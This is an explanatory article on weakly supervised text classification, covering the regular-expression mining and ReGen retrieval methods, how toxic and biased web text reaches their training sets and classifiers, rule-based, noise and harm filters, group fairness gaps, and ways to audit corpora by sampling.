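# Biased and toxic web text in training data for weakly supervised classifiers, and how to filter it before training

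## How a classifier is trained from unlabeled web text

A text classifier is a program that assigns each piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, or politics, sports, business or technology for a news story. Developers usually build one by training a model on thousands of examples that people have labeled by hand. In weak supervision, rules, keywords, a search system or another model labels the examples automatically. This saves the cost of annotation, but it means that software chooses the training examples from large collections of news, product reviews, encyclopedia articles and other web pages, and nobody reads most of what it chooses. If a collection contains abusive or prejudiced passages, some of them can become training examples, and the classifier may learn from them. Filtering the text before training is the obvious remedy,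 but filters have drawbacks and can fail.

### Labels without annotators

Weak supervision labels text using labeling functions, which are rules that either assign a class to a text or abstain. Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, give the example of a sentiment rule that returns "positive" if the word "excellent" appears, "negative" if "terrible" appears, and nothing otherwise. Such a rule covers few texts and makes many mistakes, so developers write several and use a statistical "label model" to combine their votes into a probability for each class. For one review, these might be 80 percent positive and 20 percent negative. The classifier then trains on those probabilities.

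A developer with enough text can use cruder rules, because even a rare pattern appears thousands of times in a large collection. A general corpus is a large unlabeled collection that was not gathered for the task, such as Wikipedia or a web crawl. The passages that a method selects from it, each with its automatic label, form the selected training set. The downstream classifier is the model that is trained on this set and then used. Papers in this area often call this "zero-shot" classification because the developer supplies no labeled examples of the task.

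In *Don't Prompt, Search! Mining-based Zero-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Van de Kar, Xia and colleagues (2022) used regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, to select training examples from about a tenth of C4, a public collection of web pages cleaned by fixed rules. Each sentence that followed "is good." or "was good." became a positive example, and each sentence that followed "is bad." or "was bad." became a negative one. "Good" and "bad" are verbalizers, words that stand for a class. The full list also included "great", "awesome" and "incredible" for the positive class and "awful", "terrible" and "horrible" for the negative class. They left out the sentence containing the verbalizer because a classifier could otherwise do well in training by spotting that word. They kept up to 40,000 examples per class and used them to fine-tune RoBERTa-base, an encoder language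 model already trained on general text, with roughly 125 million parameters.

The labels were rough. The positive examples included "Once home, we began priming", and the negative ones included a sentence about a device that "performed amazing!!" The researchers checked 20 mined sentences by hand and found that 40 percent showed weak or neutral sentiment. They then had RoBERTa label the mined sentences by filling in a blank after each one ("It was ___"). Of the sentences where the two labels differed, they dropped the 10 percent on which RoBERTa was most confident. Average accuracy on five sets of reviews rose from 85.4 to 87.4 percent. Filtering with a classifier trained on human-labeled data would have raised it to 91.4 percent, compared with 94.2 percent for training on human labels directly. A better filter could therefore have caught the examples responsible for about two thirds of the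 original 8.8-point shortfall, which explains why later work on these methods put so much effort into dealing with wrong labels.

### ReGen, step by step

In *REGEN*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) also searched a general corpus, but by meaning instead of by keyword. Their corpus held about 6 million Wikipedia documents, 6 million news articles and 4 million product reviews. The only cleaning rule they describe is removing documents shorter than ten words, which they found uninformative.

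ReGen uses two models of modest size: a retriever, which finds passages, and a classifier, which learns from them. The retriever turns any text into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar content should get similar vectors. To teach it this without labels, Yu and colleagues drew two sentences at random from the same document and treated them as a matching pair, on the assumption that they share a topic. For a sentence with vector $h_i$ and a partner with vector $h_i^{+}$, in a batch of $N$ pairs, training minimizes

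$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(h_i \cdot h_i^{+})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(h_i \cdot h_j^{+})}.$$

The loss is small when a sentence is closer to its own partner than to the partners of the other sentences in the batch. The retriever's similarity scores therefore depend on which things often appear together in the corpus.

The search begins with one query per class. For sentiment the queries are "It was a great movie" and "It was a bad movie"; for news topics they are short phrases such as "sports News". The retriever $R$ scores every document $d$ in the corpus $D$ by the dot product of its vector with that of the query $q$, and takes the $k$ best for each class $i$:

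$$f(q,d) = R(q)\cdot R(d), \qquad T_i^{1} = \operatorname{Top-}k_{\,d \in D}\; f(q_i, d).$$

In the first round, $k$ is 100 for sentiment and 50 for topics. The match is deliberately loose. For example, the positive examples in the final set include a parent's review of an alphabet toy, which has nothing to do with films and which a search for the query's words would have missed.

A single verbalizer describes its class poorly. The word "sports", for example, does not capture specific topics such as the Super Bowl or a cup tie between Burnley and Manchester City. In the second and third rounds, ReGen therefore joins the original phrase to each document from the previous round and searches again with each expanded query. Each query retrieves 20 more documents for sentiment, or 10 for topics. At 20 documents per query, a sentiment class can grow from 100 documents to at most 2,000 and then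 40,000, less duplicates and whatever the filter removes. ReGen keeps a random sample of no more than 3,000 per class. The few documents from the first round therefore influence most of the later search, which affects how bias spreads.

After each round comes a consistency filter. Every retrieved passage $x$ carries the label $y$ of the query that found it. The classifier from the previous round, whose probability for class $c$ is $p_c^{\,t-1}(x)$, makes its own prediction, and ReGen keeps the passage only if the two agree:

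$$\tilde{T}^{\,t} = \{(x,y) \in T^{\,t} : \arg\max_c\, p_c^{\,t-1}(x) = y\}.$$

The first round has no earlier classifier, so a pretrained model that fills in the blank in "It was a ___ movie" takes its place. The retriever had labeled one review as negative although it opened with "how can people dislike this charming film", and the filter removed it.

Each round ends by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on the remaining passages. Yu and colleagues soften the labels slightly, so that in a two-class task the assigned class gets a target of 0.95 instead of 1 and the other class gets 0.05 instead of 0. This keeps the classifier from becoming too confident about labels that may be wrong.

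ReGen averaged 83.0 percent across nine test sets, compared with 79.6 percent for the regular-expression method on the same corpus. These averages combine accuracy on eight sets with F1, a score that combines precision and recall, on the ninth. ReGen did better on sentiment (89.3 percent) than on topics (76.6 percent). Much of its gain over regular expressions came from cleaner labels. Yu and colleagues compared the labels in the selected training sets with the predictions of a larger model trained on human-labeled data. The predictions matched 98.6 percent of ReGen's sentiment labels and 86.0 percent of its topic labels, compared with 81.5 and 75.9 percent for regular expressions. Repeated retrieval also helped. When the same number of passages came from a single round, accuracy on AG News, a standard set of news stories in four topics, fell from 85.0 to 83.0 percent.

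### What large language models changed

Both methods are now outdated. They relied on finding examples whose label could be guessed from a keyword or a query, because the models of the time were poor at labeling arbitrary text from an instruction. Large language models do that well enough to serve as annotators. *REGEN* took a small step in this direction by using GPT-4 to supply ten extra keywords per class, and accuracy on DBPedia, a set of Wikipedia topics, rose from 87.6 to 88.5 percent.

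In a later approach, a large "teacher" model labels text and a small "student" model trains on the labels. *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) used a GPT model to sort news articles in Slovenian, Croatian, Greek and Catalan by topic, a task close to ReGen's news task. The students, small BERT-type encoders like RoBERTa, came near the teacher's performance. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B mark 11,451 tweets as relevant or irrelevant to a concrete cyber threat. Four small encoders trained on those labels alone had F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.93. The same encoders scored between 0.94 and 0.95 after training on only 1,497 human-labeled tweets, so a machine label was still much less useful than a human one. The tweets also came from 112 accounts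 that the researchers had chosen, a much more controlled source than a web crawl.

Running the teacher model on every text in a web-scale corpus is too expensive. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier of 140 million parameters, first on a million labels from a small Llama model and then on 80,000 from the largest, Llama-3.1-405B. The classifier then sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) by topic and format. Other researchers have the teacher label only selected texts. *Applying LLMs to Active Learning* (2025) uses a selection rule to send a GPT model the unlabeled texts likely to be most informative, such as those on which several classifiers disagree, rather than those closest to an example sentence like "It was a great movie". *LLM on a Budget* (2025) also aims to limit how much the teacher has to label.

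Language models are now also used with the older methods of keyword rules and retrieval. Lam and colleagues have a language model write keyword rules and combine them with classifiers trained on a small labeled sample. Across eleven datasets, the combined rules labeled an average of 98.9 percent of the texts. In *CRAFT Your Dataset* (2024), Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues searched C4, Wikipedia and two other collections for documents similar to a few hand-written examples, then had a language model rewrite the results as training samples. These samples were for question answering and summarization, not classification.

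Other methods use no corpus and have the language model write the examples. Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Training Data with Language Models*, gave an early model the prompt "Rating: 5.0", which it continued with a favorable review. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that recent research increasingly uses generated data as good natural text grows scarce. Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, generated 200 examples per label in eleven languages and found that small models trained on them beat the generator by about 10 percentage points on average. On sentiment in English and German, however, the fine-tuned encoder stayed about 5 points behind the generator. Generated examples were also less varied than human ones, so adding more of them soon stopped helping.

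A teacher that labels web pages doesn't change their wording, so harmful text in the corpus can still enter the selected training set. The corpus of Wettig and colleagues had gone through heuristic rules and deduplication, much like the older corpora. When a model writes the examples instead, web text influences them indirectly, through the data on which the model was trained.

### The warning in ReGen's ethics statement

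In the ethics statement at the end of their paper, Yu and colleagues warn that the corpora came from the internet and were "only filtered with some rules", so the text may contain harmful information and biases undesirable for the target task. They advise users to apply "bias reduction and correction techniques" first and remove biased text from the corpus.

The risk is a reasonable guess, but the paper tests neither it nor the suggested remedy. The paper measures accuracy, F1, running time, the correctness and diversity of the selected passages, and their similarity to real task data. Four volunteers rated samples for correctness, informativeness and diversity. The paper does not count toxic passages, compare the classifier's errors across social groups, or measure the effect of training on a cleaned corpus.

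Its wording goes back to *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* by Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), which Yu and colleagues cite for the remedy. Schick and colleagues wrote that large datasets are typically internet crawls "only filtered with some basic rules", and that they therefore contain biases "undesirable or outright harmful for many potential applications". They were describing the crawls used to train GPT-2 and T5, two language models that generate text. The claim was then applied to an encyclopedia and a collection of product reviews, which are different material, without a new count of the biased text. The phrase about reduction and correction also has an earlier version in Meng and colleagues (2022), who wrote that their method would work alongside "any bias reduction and correction techniques".

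ReGen's citation also fits its advice badly, because Schick and colleagues did not propose a way to clean a corpus. Their method works while a language model is generating text. It lowers the probability of words that become more likely when the prompt describes the text as containing, for example, racist language. They presented it partly as a way to avoid careful dataset curation, which they considered important but very expensive at the scale of language model training data. They also had a model judge whether a text has an undesirable property. This could be used to detect such text in a corpus, but they tested it on sentences written by a language model.

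### Toxicity, bias and three kinds of filter

The ethics statement mentions "harmful information" and "biases" close together, but the two need different treatment. Toxic text is abusive, hateful, threatening or obscene. Toxicity is a property of a single passage, and in practice a passage counts as toxic if a particular detector or annotator scores it that way. Schick and colleagues shorten the definition used by Perspective API, a widely used scoring service, to "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language".

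Bias is a systematic link between a social group and a label or trait that the task does not justify. It is usually a property of a whole collection. For example, if most retrieved news stories containing the word "Muslim" concern violence, or most reviews mentioning an immigrant owner are negative, a classifier can learn to treat the identity term (the word that names the group) as evidence for a class, even if each story is accurate and each review polite. Text can also be toxic without being biased, as when a review curses the maker of a broken blender but says nothing about any group. Schick and colleagues note that Perspective API does not explicitly measure many of the biases known from language models, so a low toxicity score is weak evidence that a corpus is unbiased.

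Rule-based cleaning, one of three kinds of filter used in this work, removes text by fixed criteria such as minimum length, banned words or blocked sites. Examples include ReGen's ten-word rule and C4's banned-word list, which includes "sex" and "nudity". Such rules miss a lot of low-quality text. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish language model, reports that they did not remove grammatical but worthless gambling and advertising pages, so the model's developers had to train a separate quality classifier.

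A noise filter removes examples whose automatic label looks wrong. ReGen's consistency check and the blank-filling step of van de Kar and colleagues are both noise filters. Current filters often use a language model. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein (2026) used one to score how well each text supports its declared label, then discarded the poorly supported examples. The model's judgments agreed only moderately with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (2025) uses the trained classifier to relabel the whole corpus after each round, so doubtful examples switch labels instead of being removed.

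A harm filter removes text that a detector judges toxic or biased, whatever its label. Neither ReGen nor the regular-expression method has one. Four invented passages, all retrieved as examples of negative reviews, make the division of labor plain:

| Passage, labeled "negative" | Rule-based cleaning | Noise filter | Harm filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Awful. Avoid." | removes it (too short) | keeps it | keeps it |
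| A long review that praises the film | keeps it | removes it (wrong label) | keeps it |
| A long pan that insults the cast's ethnicity without using a banned word | keeps it | keeps it (right label) | removes it, if the detector works |
| One of many civil complaints that mention a restaurant owner's nationality | keeps it | keeps it | probably keeps it |

The insulting review is a good example by the noise filter's standard because its sentiment is clear and both models agree on it, so it stays in the training set through every round. Better noise filters, which account for much of the progress since 2022, don't remove it. All three filters miss the civil complaints because the problem is how many there are and which label they share.

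### Measuring differences between groups

Whether any of this reaches the downstream classifier is a matter of comparing its behavior on texts about different groups. The usual measures rest on two error rates. Call one class "positive" in the technical sense, meaning the class that the classifier is looking for. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive texts that the classifier marks as positive. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative texts that it wrongly marks as positive:

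$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN},$$

where $TP$ and $FP$ count the correct and incorrect positive predictions, and $TN$ and $FN$ the correct and incorrect negative ones.

A fairness gap is a difference between groups in one of these rates or in the rate of positive predictions. The demographic parity gap is the difference in how often the classifier predicts "positive", regardless of the true label. The equal opportunity gap is the difference in true positive rates.

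Take a sentiment classifier and 200 restaurant reviews, 100 that mention group A and 100 that mention group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly favorable reviews | 60 | 40 |
| of these, marked favorable | 54 | 30 |
| Truly unfavorable reviews | 40 | 60 |
| of these, marked favorable | 4 | 6 |
| True positive rate | 54/60 = 0.90 | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 4/40 = 0.10 | 6/60 = 0.10 |
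| Share marked favorable | 58/100 = 0.58 | 36/100 = 0.36 |

The equal opportunity gap is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, so the classifier is more likely to misclassify a favorable review if it mentions group B. The demographic parity gap is 0.58 − 0.36 = 0.22, and the false positive rate is the same for both groups. Overall accuracy is 87 percent, close to what ReGen reaches on sentiment, but accuracy alone would not show either gap.

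The measures can give different results for the same classifier. A classifier that made no mistakes on these reviews would have an equal opportunity gap of zero but a demographic parity gap of 0.20, because 60 percent of the reviews about group A are favorable and only 40 percent of those about group B are. Which gap matters depends on how the classifier is used. For a classifier that detects abusive comments, "positive" means abusive, and the harm often comes from flagging harmless comments that mention a group, which are false positives. A reported "fairness gap" is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states which rate was compared.

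## What rule-based cleaning leaves in news, reviews and encyclopedia text

ReGen's ethics statement describes its corpora as text crawled from the internet, but only the news articles come from a general web crawl. The reviews come from Amazon, and the encyclopedia articles come from Wikipedia's downloadable database copies. Different people wrote and screened the text in each collection before Yu and colleagues applied their ten-word minimum, so each collection needs to be checked for different harms.

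The ten-word rule probably removed little. In Yu and colleagues' counts, news articles fall from 11.9 million before preprocessing to 6 million afterwards, and reviews fall from 24 million to 4 million, while Wikipedia stays at 6 million. Hardly any news article is shorter than ten words, so the rule cannot explain the loss of half of them. Yu and colleagues used subsets of the news and review collections, which probably accounts for most of the difference. To find out what ReGen could retrieve, one would therefore have to examine those subsets rather than the published collections.

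### News

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built the news collection RealNews to train a model that writes and detects fake articles. They took pages from the December 2016 to March 2019 releases of Common Crawl, a public web archive, and kept those on the 5,000 news domains that Google News indexed. They extracted each article's text, headline, author and date and removed duplicates, which left 120 gigabytes.

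The domain list is the only one of these steps related to content, and it admits or excludes whole sites. An admitted site contributes its opinion columns and quotations from extremists along with its reporting. Being indexed by Google News also does not guarantee that a site is accurate.

The nearest measurement of what this can let in is for OpenWebText, a collection of about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) matched the news pages in it to published ratings of each site's factual reliability. Less reliable sites tended to have a larger share of toxic pages, though the relationship was moderate (a rank correlation of −0.35). Among the rated news pages that OpenWebText shares with GPT-2's training text, at least 12 percent, or 272,000, came from sites of low or mixed reliability. The share in RealNews may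 well be lower, since Google News screens sources more strictly than Reddit's voting does.

Unreliable articles are hard to spot by their style. Zellers and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate articles from sites the researchers classed as propaganda, such as Infowars and Natural News, and the average trustworthiness score was 2.19 out of 3. A retriever that selects text by its similarity to "politics News" is no better equipped to distinguish such articles from ordinary reporting.

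A developer who rebuilt a news corpus from recent crawls would probably get a higher share of misinformation. Many publishers now disallow crawlers that supply AI companies in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared about 3,200 reputable news sites with about 500 misinformation sites that had such a file. Of the reputable sites, 60.0 percent disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites had been 23 percent in September 2023. Between 40 and 50 percent of reputable sites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler, compared with under 5 percent of misinformation sites.

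Suppose a crawl used to include nine reputable sites for every misinformation site. If 45 percent of the reputable sites and 5 percent of the misinformation sites drop out, the share of misinformation sites rises from 10 to 16 percent. This is only a rough guide, because sites differ greatly in how many articles they publish, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured what sites permit rather than what corpora contain. RealNews ends in 2019, before this wave of blocking.

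### Product reviews

The reviews come from Amazon, which prohibits abusive posts and removes some of them. Open abuse is therefore probably rarer in them than in a web crawl, but this is a guess. The large audits described below cover web pages, so their rates should not be applied to reviews.

Bias in politely worded text is the more likely problem. Many shoppers complain about "cheap Chinese" chargers or tools, meaning where the products were made. The word "Chinese" could therefore be associated with low ratings in product reviews. ReGen's sentiment classifier, trained partly on such reviews, is also tested on Yelp restaurant reviews, where "Chinese" describes the food and often the owners.

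Each review comes with a star rating, so an auditor can measure this kind of link without labeling anything. Within one product category, the auditor compares the share of one- and two-star ratings among reviews that contain an identity term with the share among the rest. Staying within a category matters because reviews of some products, such as books on religion, mention groups more often, and those products may have unusual ratings for other reasons. A classifier can learn from a large difference whether or not it reflects prejudice among the reviewers.

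### Wikipedia

Volunteers write Wikipedia and usually delete insults and vandalism quickly, although a copy of the database can include bad edits that nobody has reversed yet. Some indirect evidence suggests that its text is milder than the web at large. Gehman and colleagues tested CTRL, a language model with settings for writing like web pages or like Wikipedia. Without a prompt, the Wikipedia setting produced less toxic text than the web setting. The difference nearly disappeared when they prompted the model with the harmless first halves of sentences from the web. In 25 attempts per prompt, it wrote something toxic at least once for 44 percent of the prompts in the Wikipedia setting and 50 percent in the web setting. This is only weak evidence about the articles themselves, because both settings belong to one model trained on all its sources.

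Wikipedia's better-known problem is its uneven coverage of people. The English edition has far more biographies of men than of women, and it covers people from North America and Europe much more thoroughly than people from elsewhere. This affects DBPedia, the Wikipedia topic task in ReGen, because two of its 14 classes, "athlete" and "artist", consist mostly of biographies. If four in five of the retrieved athletes are men, "he" and "his" become weak evidence for "athlete", and an article about a sportswoman contains slightly less evidence for that class.

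Reading the articles one at a time would not reveal this imbalance, so an auditor has to count the biographies retrieved for each class. The auditor can group them by gender and citizenship using Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, which records both for many of the people with articles.

### What fixed rules catch

Fixed rules test a document's form rather than its meaning, so an eleven-word insult passes ReGen's minimum length. Removing duplicates helps against a slogan posted on a thousand pages, but it leaves one copy. Blocking listed sites does not remove an abusive guest column on an approved site. Banned-word lists come closest to testing content, but they also remove harmless pages that contain a listed word.

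Rule-based cleaning worked fairly well against crude junk in one test. Some website owners sabotage AI crawlers with Nepenthes, a tool that traps them in an endless maze of worthless generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reproduced the cleaning steps behind FineWeb, a large corpus made from Common Crawl, and ran archived maze pages through them. Only 3.0 percent of the pages got through. A search of more than 443 million published FineWeb documents found only one maze page.

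The cleaning steps did much worse on well-formed text. Texts from published poisoning attacks, written to corrupt a model, passed them about as often as their clean counterparts did. An articulate racist essay is a similar case because it is also well formed.

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, found the same weakness in a more sophisticated filter. They scored web pages by perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on good text such as Wikipedia predicts a page's wording, and divided the pages into three equal groups. Pages with three or more sexual terms made up 3.11 percent of the worst group and 0.42 percent of the best. For pages with three or more terms from a hate-speech list, the figures were 8.26 and 6.19 percent. One of their two trained detectors flagged slightly more hate speech in the best group than in the worst (5.77 against 5.66 percent).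 A fluency filter removes the keyword lists and fragments that often make up pornographic sites, but it misses hate speech written in complete sentences.

### Audits of web corpora

Three audits have measured what remains in large web collections after cleaning. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API to score OpenWebText and the training text of GPT-2, each about 8 million documents, and counted a document as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more. OpenAI had excluded pages linked from a list of offensive Reddit communities when it collected GPT-2's text, but the toxic share was still twice that of OpenWebText. The exclusions were therefore not enough, though the comparison doesn't show that they were useless, because the two collections cover different periods. At least 40,000 documents in GPT-2's training text had also been posted to The_Donald, a community that Reddit had quarantined, and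 4,000 to WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned.

This audit is directly relevant to these classifiers because RoBERTa, the encoder that both ReGen and the regular-expression method fine-tune, was trained partly on OpenWebText. Even if the selected training set is completely clean, the developer starts from a model that has already learned from this text.

Luccioni and Viviano randomly sampled 1 percent of the files in Common Crawl's late 2020 release, which left 5.8 million pages after language filtering. They searched these for hate speech with a word list, with HateSonar, an older statistical classifier, and with DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts. The three methods found roughly the same amount of hate speech but often flagged different pages. For example, the word list mostly found slurs, while HateSonar also flagged debates about racial supremacy.

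The most recent of the three is the most useful for judging rule-based cleaning because it compares raw and cleaned text. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) drew a million pages each from Common Crawl, FineWeb and C4, the corpus that van de Kar and colleagues searched. They used GPT-4o to label every page as safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm. Topical pages report or discuss the harm, while toxic pages promote it.

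| Audit | Text | What counted as harmful | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | OpenWebText | Perspective score of 0.5 or more | 2.1% |
| | GPT-2's training text | the same | 4.3% |
| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl | hate speech, HateSonar | 4.0% |
| | | hate speech, DELIMIT | 5.2% |
| | | three or more listed hate terms | 6.4% |
| Mendu and colleagues | Common Crawl | any of five harms, GPT-4o | 4.1% |
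| | C4 | the same | 2.1% |
| | FineWeb | the same | 3.9% |

The toxic share falls by half from Common Crawl to C4, but nearly all of the fall is in sexual content, which drops from 2.2 to 0.5 percent. Toxic pages classed as hate and violence make up 0.2 percent of Common Crawl and 0.3 percent of both C4 and FineWeb. These differences are within the detector's error, but there is no sign of a reduction. The result fits what Luccioni and Viviano found with perplexity. Rule-based cleaning therefore appears to leave hostility toward groups in the data, and someone training a sentiment or news classifier has more reason to worry about that than about pornography.

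The cleaned corpora also contain more text that discusses harm without promoting it. These topical pages make up 3.4 percent of Common Crawl, 6.8 percent of C4 and 10.6 percent of FineWeb. Mendu and colleagues attribute the increase to the mix of sites that survive cleaning, which includes more news, health and law sites and fewer shops. Training a news classifier requires this material, and a careless harm filter could remove a lot of it.

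In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 11 open Chinese corpora and six Chinese snapshots of Common Crawl from 2021 to 2026. Many of the corpora were polluted, but the amount varied widely, and the kind of pollution on the web changed over the years. A rate measured on one corpus or one year's crawl is therefore a poor substitute for checking another.

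### Why the rates cannot be compared

The audits in the table do not confirm one another, even though most of their figures lie between 2 and 6 percent. For hate speech in Common Crawl, Luccioni and Viviano report 4.0 to 6.4 percent, while Mendu and colleagues report 0.2 percent for hate and violence together, a difference of at least twentyfold. Adding the topical pages raises the second figure only to 1.4 percent. The samples came from different crawls, but most of the gap must come from what each detector treats as hate.

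The threshold matters just as much. Luccioni and Viviano counted a page if it contained at least three terms from their list. For the same pages and list, the share would have been 17.8 percent with a threshold of one term and 1.2 percent with a threshold of ten.

Whether a text counts as toxic also depends on the unit being scored. In an article of ten equally long paragraphs, nine might score 0.05 for toxicity and one 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the article is harmless by its average score of 0.135 but toxic by its highest paragraph score. If the auditor counts paragraphs instead, a tenth of the text is toxic. Scoring the whole article at once can give yet another result. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) reports different Perspective API scores for a whole document, for the average of its 2,000-character pieces and for the average of its 5,000-character pieces. When Mendu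 and colleagues tested Perspective for comparison, they cut pages into 500-character pieces and used the highest score.

An audit should use the same unit the classifier will train on, which is a sentence for the regular-expression method. If 2 percent of the documents in a corpus contain a single toxic sentence, and each document has 20 sentences, only 0.1 percent of the sentences are toxic.

Detector errors add a further distortion. In a set of 491 pages labeled by two specialists, 87 percent of the pages GPT-4o flagged as toxic were toxic, and it detected 79 percent of all the toxic pages. Both figures were lower for hate and violence, at 73 and 61 percent, mainly because of pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it. But Mendu and colleagues had chosen the pages to include plenty of harmful and borderline material. On random pages, where toxic text is much rarer, false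 alarms could make up a larger share of what the detector flags.

Comparisons within one audit are safer because the detector, threshold and unit stay the same. The change from Common Crawl to C4 is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

### Auditing a corpus by hand

Since no published rate carries over reliably, a developer has to measure the corpus at hand, and the most dependable way is to draw documents at random and read them. The number needed depends on the expected rate $p$ and the acceptable error $e$. For 95 percent confidence it is

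$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}.$$

To estimate a rate of about 2 percent to within half a percentage point, this gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.005^2} \approx 3{,}012.$$

A sample of 3,000 documents is enough whether the corpus has 6 million articles or 600 million. One reader can read the sample in about 50 hours, at a minute per document.

A smaller sample with no harmful text in it can still come from a corpus that contains many harmful documents. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding nothing in 300 random documents is $(1-p)^{300}$. This chance is about 5 percent when $p$ is 1 percent, so a clean sample of 300 is compatible with a rate of about 1 percent, or 160,000 harmful documents in a corpus of 16 million. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of documents read gives the approximate rate at which a clean sample would have the same 5 percent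 chance.

The auditor should sample each source separately. In a pooled sample of 3,000 from ReGen's corpus, only about 750 documents would be reviews, and the margin of error for a 2 percent rate among them would be one percentage point. Pooling would also hide a bad source if the other two were good. It makes sense to divide the news sample further by site reliability, given what Gehman and colleagues found, and to divide the sample from any web crawl by year.

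Random reading becomes inefficient when the harm is rare. At the 0.3 percent that Mendu and colleagues report for hate and violence in C4, a sample of 3,000 would contain about nine cases, and nine cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.14 to 0.57 percent. A detector can help here without having the final word. Suppose it flags 2 percent of a corpus. The auditor reads 500 flagged documents and finds that 300 are harmful, then reads 2,500 unflagged ones and finds 5. The estimated rate is

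$$0.02 \times \frac{300}{500} + 0.98 \times \frac{5}{2{,}500} \approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 percent, with a margin of about 0.2 points. Reading 3,000 documents at random would have given a margin of about 0.4. The exercise also shows that the detector finds roughly 86 percent of the harmful text, although that figure rests on only five missed documents.

Checking a detector requires reading unflagged documents as well as flagged ones, because the rate at which reader and detector agree can be misleading on its own. Gehman and colleagues agreed with Perspective on 88 percent of the 100 documents they judged. On random text such a percentage would mean little, because if 2 percent of documents are toxic, a detector that never flags anything agrees with a perfect reader 98 percent of the time.

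At least two people should read each document independently, because the judgments are difficult. The two specialists who labeled pages for Mendu and colleagues each had more than five years of experience, yet their agreement was only 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each reader should note whether a passage endorses a hateful statement or merely reports it, which group it concerns, and which source it came from. For news, they should also look up the site, since the crowd workers' ratings of propaganda show that people can tell little from an article's style.

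The site a text comes from isn't conclusive either. In *Going over FineWeb with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) searched for the phrase "vaccines cause autism" in part of an English FineWeb collection selected for educational value. Only one of the top five results plainly asserted the claim. Another answered the question of whether vaccines cause autism with "No". A third was on Infowars, but it was an Associated Press report on a court case.

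Counting search hits is therefore a bad way to estimate how much misinformation a corpus contains. Searching is better than sampling for finding rare clusters. A random sample of three thousand documents will almost certainly miss a few hundred pages from one extremist forum, while a search for a phrase common on that forum finds them in under a second. Zhang and colleagues find such phrases without knowing them in advance. They train a tokenizer, a program that builds a vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together, on a small sample of the corpus. Spam and advertising slogans that are frequent enough become entries in the vocabulary, where a person can spot them.

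All of this describes the general corpus, but the classifier trains only on the selected training set. Retrieval is not random, so the rate in that set can be much higher or lower. For example, a search for text like "It was a bad movie" favors angry writing. ReGen keeps at most 3,000 passages per class, so a two-class sentiment classifier trains on no more than 6,000, and one person could read all of them in about 100 hours. The regular-expression method keeps up to 40,000 sentences per class, and reading a random 3,000 from each class would give the same half-point margin as before.

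## How biased text in the corpus reaches the classifier

Biased web text can reach a weakly supervised classifier through the selected training set, where a group may appear more often under one label than under another. It can also reach the classifier through the pretrained encoder, which has learned before fine-tuning how web pages, news and encyclopedia articles describe groups.

In most uses of a pretrained encoder, people choose and label the fine-tuning data, so unchecked web text enters mainly through the encoder. In ReGen it also enters through the training data, and the two routes are connected because pretrained models help select that data. Yu and colleagues built the retriever by further training an existing encoder, Condenser, on the same corpus that it would search. A pretrained model also does the filtering in the first round.

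A developer can read and edit 6,000 selected passages, but can do little about the text RoBERTa was pretrained on except choose another encoder or try to alter its weights.

### How selection creates a bias

Suppose a retriever finds 3,000 passages each for "bad" and "great", the most that ReGen keeps per class, and a certain group appears in 120 of the "bad" passages and 30 of the "great" ones. A passage that mentions the group is then four times as likely to be labeled negative as positive. The natural logarithm of this ratio, the log-odds, is 1.39. It would be zero if both labels were equally likely.

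The imbalance could arise because reviewers really complain more about businesses connected with the group, or because the retriever gives the group's name a vector close to that of "bad" when the two often occur in the same documents. The classifier trains only on the passages and their labels, so it can learn the same link in either case.

The link can change the predicted label of a mildly favorable restaurant review. If the review's other words favor the positive label by 3 to 1, a mention of the group can shift the odds to 4 to 3 for the negative label in a simple classifier that multiplies the odds from each word. The classifier then labels the review negative, with a probability of 57 percent. RoBERTa processes words in context and may not behave so simply, but training favors the use of any feature that predicts the labels.

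Such errors would barely lower overall accuracy. If 2.5 percent of the test reviews mention the group and half of those are favorable, getting all of those favorable reviews wrong lowers accuracy by only 1.25 percentage points.

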